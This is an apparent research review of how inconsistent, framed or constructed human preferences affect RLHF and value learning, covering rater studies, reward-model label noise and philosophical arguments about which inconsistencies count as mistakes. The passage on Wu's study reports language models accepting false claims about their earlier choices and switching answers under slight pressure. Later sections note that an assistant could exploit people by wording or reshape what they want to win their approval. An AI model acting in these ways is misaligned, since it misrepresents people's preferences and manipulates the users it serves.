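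People were consistent in 74% of comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". These rates come from only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. A change from a slight preference to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so not all of the 32% of comparisons that were inconsistent were reversals. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, where firm preferences should be most likely.

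The researchers then built their reward model from 291 clear preferences and left out the slight ones. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people who were not in its training data, close to how often people with clear preferences agreed with themselves. Dropping slight preferences gives a cleaner signal, but a model trained this way never learns from the judgments people are least sure about.

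Annotators' preferences also depend on how they are asked. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked annotators to score single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to compare the same answers in pairs. The scores and the comparisons disagreed in 58% of 500 cases. This resembles the reversals between choosing and pricing bets, but the figure overstates the resemblance because it includes cases where two answers got the same score and the annotator preferred one in the comparison. Some of the 58% may also be ordinary disagreement between annotators, who matched their colleagues' majority verdict only 63% of the time.

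Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged the results by comparing answers, the model trained on comparisons showed a gain of 11.2 points over the original system, compared with 5.3 for the other. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4 and 5 points. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of feedback will therefore tend to overestimate the improvement.

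### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should ask whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random answers, which suggested that many of them had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

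| Kind of response | What lies behind it | What they would do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A misunderstanding or a lapse of attention | Fix the task or screen the raters |
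| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it |

PRISM, the dataset of real people's judgments that Singh and colleagues used, contains 44 cases in which a person scored the same answer to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a chatbot's reply that only repeated the question.

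Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The changes in score are real, but the classification depends on how the researchers read each exchange. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any preference someone might plausibly have about it, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk went into that category. But a low score for a greeting might also mean that the rater was annoyed with the conversation. Because the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, the 25 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

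Their broader figure for PRISM is weaker evidence. They report 136 inconsistent pairs of ratings out of 683, but only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed, and even a small difference can justify a different score.

### Two wordings of a dangerous request

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful various requests to an AI system are. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests that up to 100 people had scored. They judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words, so that a person's two scores should match:

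| Subject of the request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

One person gave the reactor request a score of 100 when it mentioned "ignoring alarms" and 0 when it mentioned suppressing the automatic shutdown. Across the three pairs, 71% of people's scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

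Only the reactor request looks like a classic framing effect, in which a change of wording pushes people in one direction. For the app, large differences in both directions cancelled out. The same pattern would appear if people scored the request erratically however it was worded. PluriHarms didn't ask anyone to score the same wording twice, which would have shown whether the wording or erratic scoring caused the differences.

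The paper also gives an overall inconsistency rate of 36% for PluriHarms, but this is misleading because it covers all seven pairs, including four in which one request really is worse than the other, such as a request for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. Of the 240 differences counted in the rate, about 106 were in the direction the researchers considered correct.

Their follow-up survey of 15 people, which included two pairs of reworded items, produced too little evidence to confirm anything. Two participants changed a score by 15 points or more, and the average shift was statistically significant for only one pair.

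### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The best-known result in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. Its meaning depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues identified these raters. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance for randomly chosen requests

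where both variances use the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores for one theme are as scattered as their scores for unrelated requests. Raters with ratios below the median scored requests 13 points higher on average than the rest.

This measure doesn't involve asking anyone the same question twice. Suppose five requests about self-injury range from advice on prevention to detailed instructions. One rater thinks the whole subject is dangerous and scores all five between 85 and 95. Another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their scores for other subjects are equally varied, the second rater has the higher ratio and is more likely to be filtered out, even if they would give the same five scores next month.

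The same mechanism could explain why the supposedly consistent raters were stricter. People who consider every mention of a subject harmful will give high scores that vary little. The 18.6% figure is good evidence that majority verdicts depend on which raters a developer keeps, but poor evidence that unstable preferences distorted those verdicts. In simulations with five raters per request, keeping only the low-ratio raters changed 17 verdicts, and keeping only the high-ratio raters changed 11. Randomly chosen halves of the group would have been a useful comparison.

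Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. As a better test of raters, they suggest repeating about 5% of the questions, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, this would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. But the test would pass both a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean comforting, although they are answering different questions.

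### Raters who don't notice a swap

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated it by having people choose between two faces and then secretly swapping the faces. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this experiment to the rating of AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from a well-known Anthropic dataset. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

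One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which correctly described the planet Venus. Presented with the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate. Language models sorted all the justifications by content, with some human checking:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
| --- | --- |
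| An objection that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the answer on the screen | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either in particular | 35.5% |

We would expect this result if people had no preference to begin with, but also if they had one and forgot which answer they had chosen. The chosen answer was no longer visible, and a person can prefer one of two unfamiliar texts without being able to recognise it a moment later. After about a third of the swaps, people gave reasons that fit their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something about it. Some of those who defended the wrong answer may have just been following the instructions on the page.

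Many of the pairs may also have been close in quality. Participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset 56% of the time, barely more than chance. Someone who finds two answers about equally good has little reason to notice which one is on the screen.

Stronger evidence that people construct preferences comes from what they do after a swap. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people's later choices shifted towards faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions changed their voting intentions. People in those experiments seem to have inferred their preferences partly from what they thought they had chosen. Wu did not ask participants to compare the swapped pairs again, so we don't know whether the same is true of AI answers.

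The 91% also doesn't measure the error rate in training data, because each swap happened after the participant had clicked, and in ordinary rating work the developer records the click. The retest after three days is better evidence of how reliable those clicks are, despite its small size.

Language models that replace human raters have a related weakness. Wu told 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, but the models could still see their own reasoning. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still rejected the false claim almost every time. When Wu instead recalled the choice correctly but told the models that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched its choice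 91% of the time. A test that only repeats questions would miss this weakness, because a simulated rater can be very consistent when unchallenged and still change its answer under slight pressure.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. These are the results for the smaller of two models, tested on comparisons with their original labels:

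| Training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs on which the model changed its pick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

A developer who watched only the accuracy would hardly notice that one label in ten was wrong. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers was much more sensitive to wrong labels. For the smaller model, which has 86 million parameters, the gap fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a model with two billion parameters, it fell by half when 33% were wrong.

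The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2 between their scores. If a fifth of the labels are reversed, A wins 73% of the recorded comparisons (0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12), which corresponds to a gap of 1. The gap has halved, but the model still ranks A above B. By this arithmetic, a gap of 2 halves at about 20% reversed labels and a very small gap at 25%, which is between Wu's two estimates.

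A reward model should be less confident when its labels are less reliable, so a smaller gap is not harmful in itself. Noise does harm when it changes the order of the answers, because the developer then trains the language model towards worse ones. To test this, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 questions, took the answer each reward model scored highest, and scored those answers with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing answers this way shrank as more labels were wrong and disappeared when 50% were wrong.

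It had to disappear at 50%, since labels that are reversed half the time contain no information. Wu also points out that every reward model, even the one trained on those labels, gave its top pick a higher score when it had more answers to pick from. Random scores would show the same pattern, because the highest of 64 is usually higher than the highest of two. Still, this is a useful warning that developers can't judge a reward model by the scores it gives its own picks.

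Errors on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model changed its pick on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. This is worrying because raters are probably least reliable on close pairs. But Wu reversed all the close pairs, and an undecided rater would get about half of them right, so real indecision should do less damage than this test suggests.

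All these reversals also differ from a framing effect. A developer has at least a chance of noticing random errors, because they reduce the gaps between scores. A consistent bias, like the bonus for a familiar format in Xing's model, doesn't produce that sign.

### Instructions or past choices

People may soon tell AI agents what they want in ways other than rating answers. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two of them. In their experiment, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They went on to choose between 13 new pairs themselves, while agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 predicted those choices:

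| What the agent knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Their 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

Two well-chosen earlier choices worked as well as people's written instructions. Instructions written by the AI did about as well as the choices, so the information can be put into words, but people had trouble doing so. They were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent was better than the other, only 56% of people picked the better one to act for them, which is not significantly different from chance.

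The advantage of predicting people from choices rather than instructions was largest for those who showed Allais patterns. Such a person might take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a bigger one, but then take a 20% chance of the bigger prize over a 25% chance of the smaller. The second decision divides both chances by four, which should not change the person's preference under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. People who showed no such patterns were about equally predictable from choices and from instructions, while for those who showed four, predictions from choices were about seven points better.

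Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. An Allais pattern isn't incoherent in itself, because one ranking of lotteries can contain both choices. But someone who chooses erratically will also produce such patterns by accident, and will be hard to predict from any description. Repeating some of the lotteries would have helped distinguish complicated preferences from erratic ones.

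The comparison also favours choices, because choices were the standard of success. As with the scores and comparisons in the study by Bansal and colleagues, information tends to look better when it is tested with the method that produced it. The agent that followed the choices would still score higher even if the instructions expressed what people wanted on reflection and the choices contained their mistakes.

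The two agents disagreed on 25% of the lottery pairs. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both kinds of information, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts. GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own set of conflicts. Unless a developer decides how to settle such conflicts, the outcome will depend partly on which language model is used.

### Changing people's answers to suit the learner

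All of these studies take people's answers as given. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change them, so that they would fit what a learner assumes about how people choose. They used a delivery game like the one in which Knox and colleagues compared two assumptions, that people judge a clip by its total points and that they judge it by the quality of its decisions. Participants learned the rules and points of the game, then compared short routes. Some groups received help that steered them towards one way of judging:

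| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Shift towards judging by total points | Shift towards judging by decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed the relevant number beside each route | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

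For the last of these, the usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternative questions were which path had better immediate outcomes and which reflected better decision-making. The training in judging decisions did not carry over to a new game, and the researchers suspect this was because the training tired people out.

The groups were small, and the statistical tests appear to treat each person's answers as independent, so the weaker effects are uncertain. The effects can also be hard to control. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to produce one way of judging significantly increased a different one.

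Answers that fit the learner's assumption usually led it to a better reward function, but not always. People trained to judge by total points followed that rule closely, yet the learner did worse with their answers than with those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, because comparisons of total points can leave out information the learner needs.

### Better measurement or coherence produced in the person

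Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves. On this reading, they are clarifying the question, as a good survey designer would. "Which path do you prefer?" is vague, and two people with the same goal may understand it differently. Answers to a clearer question reflect that goal more closely. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) likewise treat RLHF as a kind of survey.

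This reading is reasonable for the delivery game because the researchers had told everyone what each event was worth, so there was a fixed goal to measure. Someone rating advice about a divorce or a new medical treatment has no such list of point values. If a developer teaches that person a rule for comparing answers, the rule may create a preference where there was none, and the resulting answers would look just as orderly. Whether that would be an improvement depends partly on which inconsistencies are mistakes.

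A small study suggests how this could happen. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in Britain build agents to answer questions about household energy on their behalf. Each person corrected a description of themselves, saw how an agent based on GPT-5 answered some questions, and revised the description where the agent was wrong. Afterwards, ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

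When the people and their agents separately answered a new set of questions, their answers matched only partly. People sometimes chose the neutral option, but the agents never did. The agents also gave strong answers more often and resembled one another more than the people did. One participant had complained that the agent missed a "50/50 grey area view". Most participants were satisfied with their agents despite this simple form of false coherence.

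Some participants also moved towards the agent's position. One supported requiring people on a discounted tariff to use electricity at certain times. After the agent mentioned the difficulties this could cause struggling households, the participant said the agent had captured "everything that I would want". Fell concludes that a person and an agent can come to agree because the agent has learned about the person, because the person has adopted the agent's view, or both. With 12 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show how often each happens. It is sensible to change one's mind after hearing a good argument, but an agent that records the new view as the person's original preference has misread them.

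To test which reading is right in a particular case, researchers could recruit two groups of people who have not learned any scoring rule and train each group to judge answers in a different way. They would then give each group's judgments to a learner designed for that way of judging. If both learners ranked the answers the same way, the training would have revealed preferences that people already had. If the rankings differed by more than chance, the training would have helped to create those preferences. Asking the same people the ordinary question again weeks later would show whether the effect lasts.

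Outsiders can't run such checks on the data behind most commercial systems. According to Lambert's textbook, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents on alignment since 2017 and found that they disclose too little about RLHF to judge whose views the systems reflect. Raters who receive detailed guidelines and feedback on their work will probably agree with themselves more often than the volunteers in these studies did, but outsiders can't tell how much of that consistency comes from the raters themselves unless they can see the guidelines.

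## Arguments over which inconsistencies are mistakes

If a person's inconsistency is only a mistake, a value learner that removes it may still describe correctly what the person wants. The learner produces false coherence if the inconsistency is part of what the person wants, or if the person has no settled preference at all. Choices alone can't show which case applies, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, so economists, philosophers and AI researchers have looked for other ways to decide.

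We can test their proposals on a single patient. The lung cancer problem that Tversky and Kahneman reported gave these figures for every 100 people who receive each treatment:

| | Surgery | Radiation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alive after the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Suppose a patient accepts surgery after reading this table, but refuses it and asks for radiation after reading the same facts stated as deaths (10, 32 and 66 for surgery; 0, 23 and 78 for radiation). An assistant has to tell his doctor which treatment he wants.

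### The money pump

The traditional argument for coherence is that an inconsistent person can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose someone owns A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by more than a dollar's worth. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. After accepting all three offers, the person has A again but is $3 poorer. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambler, who preferred one bet but put a higher price on the other, could be exploited in a similar way.

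The patient has only two options, but a change of wording can take the place of the third option. Suppose a clinic charges $50 to change a booking. It could tell him about the deaths from surgery so that he pays to switch to radiation, then tell him about the survivors so that he pays to switch back.

One reply is that someone who knows all three offers are coming can reason backwards from the last. If they held B, they would pay for A, so accepting B means ending up with A and $3 less. They prefer C to that, so they stop after the first offer, having paid a dollar to swap A for C, which they prefer.

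A person who looks ahead can still lose money. Suppose the trader will offer to swap the person's A for B and then, only if they decline, for C. The person can pay a dollar beforehand to cancel both offers. They expect to take C if they decline B, and they prefer B to C, so they expect to take B. They would rather keep A and lose a dollar than end up with B, so they pay, although they could have kept A for nothing by declining both offers.

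Another way out is to refuse certain trades. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Thornley and Petersen on a rule that a person never accepts an option after turning down one they prefer to it. In the last example, someone who had declined B would also have to decline C, and would keep A.

Thornley and Petersen developed this idea for people with incomplete preferences. Someone who can't rank two jobs might swap the first for the second, then swap back at a salary $1,000 lower. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but together the swaps cost them $1,000. Someone following the rule would refuse the second swap because they had already given up the same job at the higher salary.

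According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most extensive version of the argument from exploitation is Gustafsson's from 2022. It argues that preferences must be complete, then uses completeness to derive transitivity and other axioms. If people with gaps in their preferences can avoid exploitation, those axioms need a different justification.

Traders who run money pumps may also be rare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument that competitive markets eliminate them. But an assistant that talks to someone every day and has learned which wording sways that person would be much better placed to exploit them than most traders.

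Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, rejects the money pump as a foundation for the standard theory of rational choice. Hill does not consider constructing preferences a mistake in general, but still considers it irrational to favour a treatment that cures 80% of people over one that fails to cure 20%, because they are the same treatment.

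Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it gives the assistant little help in deciding which preference to correct, because a person can escape the pump by reversing any one of the three circular preferences. The patient can likewise avoid the clinic's fees by always choosing surgery or by always choosing radiation.

### What would people choose without bias?

Many behavioural economists try to fill this gap by working out what someone would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines its role in the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* recommends policies that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Thaler and Sunstein consider a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full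 attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Some choices are easy to identify as mistakes. Energy companies sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume they would rather pay less, so a customer on a more expensive tariff has made a mistake.

The mistake is harder to locate in an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. Already owning a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

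Snacks present the same problem. Workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Hunger today is a bad reason to want a Mars bar next week, but someone whose choice wasn't affected by hunger could still reasonably want either a Mars bar or an apple.

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes each person has an inner rational agent with stable preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that causes errors. Psychologists can explain much of the shell, such as how hunger directs attention to food. Advocates of purification offer no such explanation of the inner agent and just assume that it is rational. If nothing in the mind corresponds to this agent, removing the biases won't uncover its preferences.

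*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality (roughly, how someone reasons) from structural rationality (roughly, whether their attitudes fit together). An economist could ask which coherent preferences fit a person's attitudes without supposing that a hidden reasoner already has them. This answers the psychological objection, but several coherent sets of preferences might fit the same person equally well.

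*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to a choice between the principle that what is good for a person doesn't depend on the context and the principle that the person is the authority on what is good for them. The patient's case shows how these can conflict. His choices change with the wording, so if they are the authority on what is good for him, then what is good for him also changes with the wording.

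Purification would improve the patient's decision, because complete information would give him both sets of figures and unlimited cognitive ability would let him see that they are equivalent. But he would still have to weigh a 10% risk of dying from the treatment against a chance of living for five years that is 12 percentage points higher. Purification might recover his view on that trade-off if he has a firm one, but if he doesn't, an assistant that reports his "true" preference has invented it.

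### Letting people judge their own inconsistencies

A more direct approach is to show people their inconsistencies and ask what they want to do about them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first decided whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them. One rule was transitivity, under which someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Any of these decisions could affect what they earned.

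Participants then chose between gambles that had produced inconsistent choices in earlier studies. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

On average, about 85% accepted each rule. But people who accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, no less often than those who had declined it (24%). These are the results for all 468 conflicts, and for four of the six rules:

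| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change your choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
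| Take the gamble with better chances of the bigger prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the remaining cases, participants changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last ones.

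To test whether people would follow any rule an experimenter offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 11% of participants accepted these opposite rules. When participants' choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time.

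This is good evidence that many people see their own circular choices as mistakes, but the evidence for some other rules is much weaker. In a 500-person online test of the rule about mixing gambles, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and they changed them to fit its opposite equally often.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and found that people revised their choices towards a rule significantly more than towards its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the removal of an option. They then tested the second case with 451 new participants. People who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected an average of only 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. Half the participants had also accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many didn't fully understand what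 they were accepting.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the original design made the rules look too attractive. They removed the opposite rules, let people reconsider all their choices under a rule together, and included people who had declined the rule. They also chose gambles that offered a reason to break the rules. In one pair, a random number determined both payoffs:

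| Chance | First gamble | Second gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

The first gamble is better by the usual standard. Both have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 62% chance of paying at least €9 and the second only 58%. But someone who picks the first has a 20% chance of winning nothing when the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid regretting that outcome might deliberately choose the second.

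Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people on four rules. They found a violation they could clearly classify in about a quarter of the 948 pairs of person and rule. They called 70% of these violations intentional, because the person kept breaking the rule and didn't want it to apply, and 30% mistakes, because the person wanted the rule to apply and corrected their choices.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only people who had accepted a rule, whereas Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional only if the person finally rejected the rule. Their method would also count someone who never understood the rule and left everything unchanged as an intentional violator. The share of inconsistencies that are mistakes therefore depends on the rule, the gambles and the method of counting, so a learner should not assume a single figure.

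The closest evidence for the patient's case is a 2021 study by Benjamin and colleagues, which Herweg and colleagues describe. People first chose between lotteries in simple form and, separately, in compound form. When they later saw both forms together, they tended to revise their choices so that they matched.

The patient's doctor could likewise show him both sets of figures, along with his two answers. If he says that the deaths frightened him and he now wants surgery, the assistant has a good reason to treat his refusal as a mistake. But showing him both sets together is another way of framing the question, and the set he reads first may still influence him. Researchers could vary the order between patients. If the revised choices depended on the order, they would be weak evidence of what the patients already preferred.

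### Preferences about preferences

An assistant can't ask people about every conflict between their preferences. Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that an AI system learn how a person would want to settle these conflicts. People have preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting not to be prejudiced or wanting to procrastinate less. In Armstrong's simple model, something counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, endorses calling it one, and higher-order preferences override lower ones.

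The post illustrates this with a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Offered apple or blueberry pie, he orders apple. The waitress then tells him there is also cherry, and he says that in that case he will have blueberry. Most people wouldn't want an extra option to change their choice like this.

But a dinner guest might take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If the largest slice were gone, the guest would take a smaller one, so this choice also depends on an option the guest doesn't want. The guest would probably defend the choice, and an even higher preference would make it an exception to the general principle. A learner would misread the guest if it treated every context effect as an error, but it would misread many people who behaved like Morgenbesser if it accepted them all.

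The patient would probably agree that the wording shouldn't determine his treatment, which makes its influence a bias by Armstrong's standard. But this doesn't settle which of his answers the assistant should correct. If it asks whether he wants to choose out of fear of the operation, he may say no, which favours surgery. If it asks whether he wants encouraging figures to distract him from the risk, he may also say no, which favours radiation.

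Armstrong recognises that a system could influence people's higher-order preferences by choosing which questions to ask. One suggested safeguard is to learn only from data that the system can't affect, such as the person's behaviour over the previous year. That could work for someone's eating habits, but a patient facing cancer for the first time has no relevant past choices.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader objection, which also applies to purification. It argues that a person's preferences don't determine what counts as full information or which circumstances distort a choice, so researchers who use these methods rely on outside judgments about what makes a human life go well. Armstrong's approach at least gives the person a say in which judgments to use.

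### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether people always have a preference to find. In their account, people construct preferences from values such as health or honesty. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then tries to combine the results into one ordering, and then decides. Combining them can fail if the values are incommensurable, meaning that the person has no common scale for them.

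Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might be unable to rank the two, and a small improvement to one option can help distinguish this from indifference. An indifferent person would choose whichever country came with an extra $100 a year, so someone who still can't choose once the money is added wasn't indifferent.

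The patient wants to survive the treatment, which favours radiation, and to live for years afterwards, which favours surgery. If he has no settled way to weigh these goals, the wording may briefly determine how he weighs them by drawing his attention to the people who die or the people who live. He would be wrong to think the two sets of figures describe different facts, but choosing either treatment need not be a mistake. An assistant that reported a firm preference for surgery would then produce false coherence, even though it had correctly recognised that the wordings were equivalent.

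Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system which assumes people have complete preferences could, for example, steer them towards certain careers before they have formed a preference. They propose that assistants follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A standard for medical assistants might require them to present both survival and death rates, regardless of what they believe the patient wants.

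This account's weakness is that gaps are hard to verify. A patient with a strong bias and a patient with a wide gap would both change their answers with the wording, and both might still do so if surgery's results improved slightly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, but these don't show how many framing effects come from such gaps. A learner could represent a gap, for instance by giving each option a range of values, but the patient would still need a treatment.

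### Forming preferences together with an AI system

If people form preferences while they use an assistant, the assistant helps to shape those preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore want to judge AI systems by how they influence people's preferences over time, and not only by how well they satisfy them. They divide preferences into four layers, which are immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. A system would try to improve a person's wellbeing within five limits, which might apply to the patient as follows:

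| Limit | What the assistant might do for the patient |
| --- | --- |
| The layers of preference should not remain in serious conflict | Help him compare his fear of the operation with his long-term plans |
| The person should approve of the outcome afterwards | Discuss which decision he would be more likely to regret |
| The system should not change preferences too much or too fast | Avoid pressing him towards either treatment |
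| The system should not make factual errors worse | Explain that 90 survivors and 10 deaths are the same result |
| The system should keep options open when preferences are uncertain | Ask whether one treatment would leave the other available |

The limit on influence compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention:

sum over time of the distance between preferences with the system and under the baseline ≤ limit

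There is also a cap on the change at each step. Choosing the baseline is the hard part. The doctor has to describe surgery one way or the other, and either description influences the patient. Thaler and Sunstein make a similar point about cafeterias, which have to display some dishes more prominently than others.

Approval after the fact is also an unreliable guide. A patient who chooses surgery and lives for five years will probably approve of the decision, but one who dies during the operation can't object. An assistant could win approval by changing what the patient wants, which is one reason to limit its influence separately.

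The limit on inner conflict has its own risk, because an assistant could reduce the patient's conflict by persuading him to stop caring about one of his two values. Its coherent description of him would then be accurate only because it had changed him.

Kanwal and Tran offer a framework rather than a working system. They leave the measures, limits and baseline open, and acknowledge that other sets of limits are possible. Still, their approach suggests what an assistant could do now if the patient reads both sets of figures, talks through the risks and settles on surgery. The assistant should record this as a preference he formed during that conversation, along with the figures and questions that led to it.

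## Ways for a learner to represent inconsistency

An assistant cannot record how a patient arrived at a preference if it uses a reward model that only gives each option a single number. Machine learning researchers and economists have proposed richer models, which differ in the kinds of inconsistency they can represent and in how an assistant using them should respond to it.

A useful test case is a person who chooses A over B 82% of the time, B over C 73%, and C over A 62%. A learner that fits one score per option to equal numbers of each comparison will always select A, even though the person usually picks C over A. A mixture of strict rankings can't fit this person either, because the three rates add up to 2.17 and the total for any such mixture is at most 2.

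### A range of scores for each option

The smallest change is to replace each option's score with a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, start from hidden context, meaning anything the learner doesn't see that affects a person's answer, such as the person's income, their mood or the wording of the question. They write the value of option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context.

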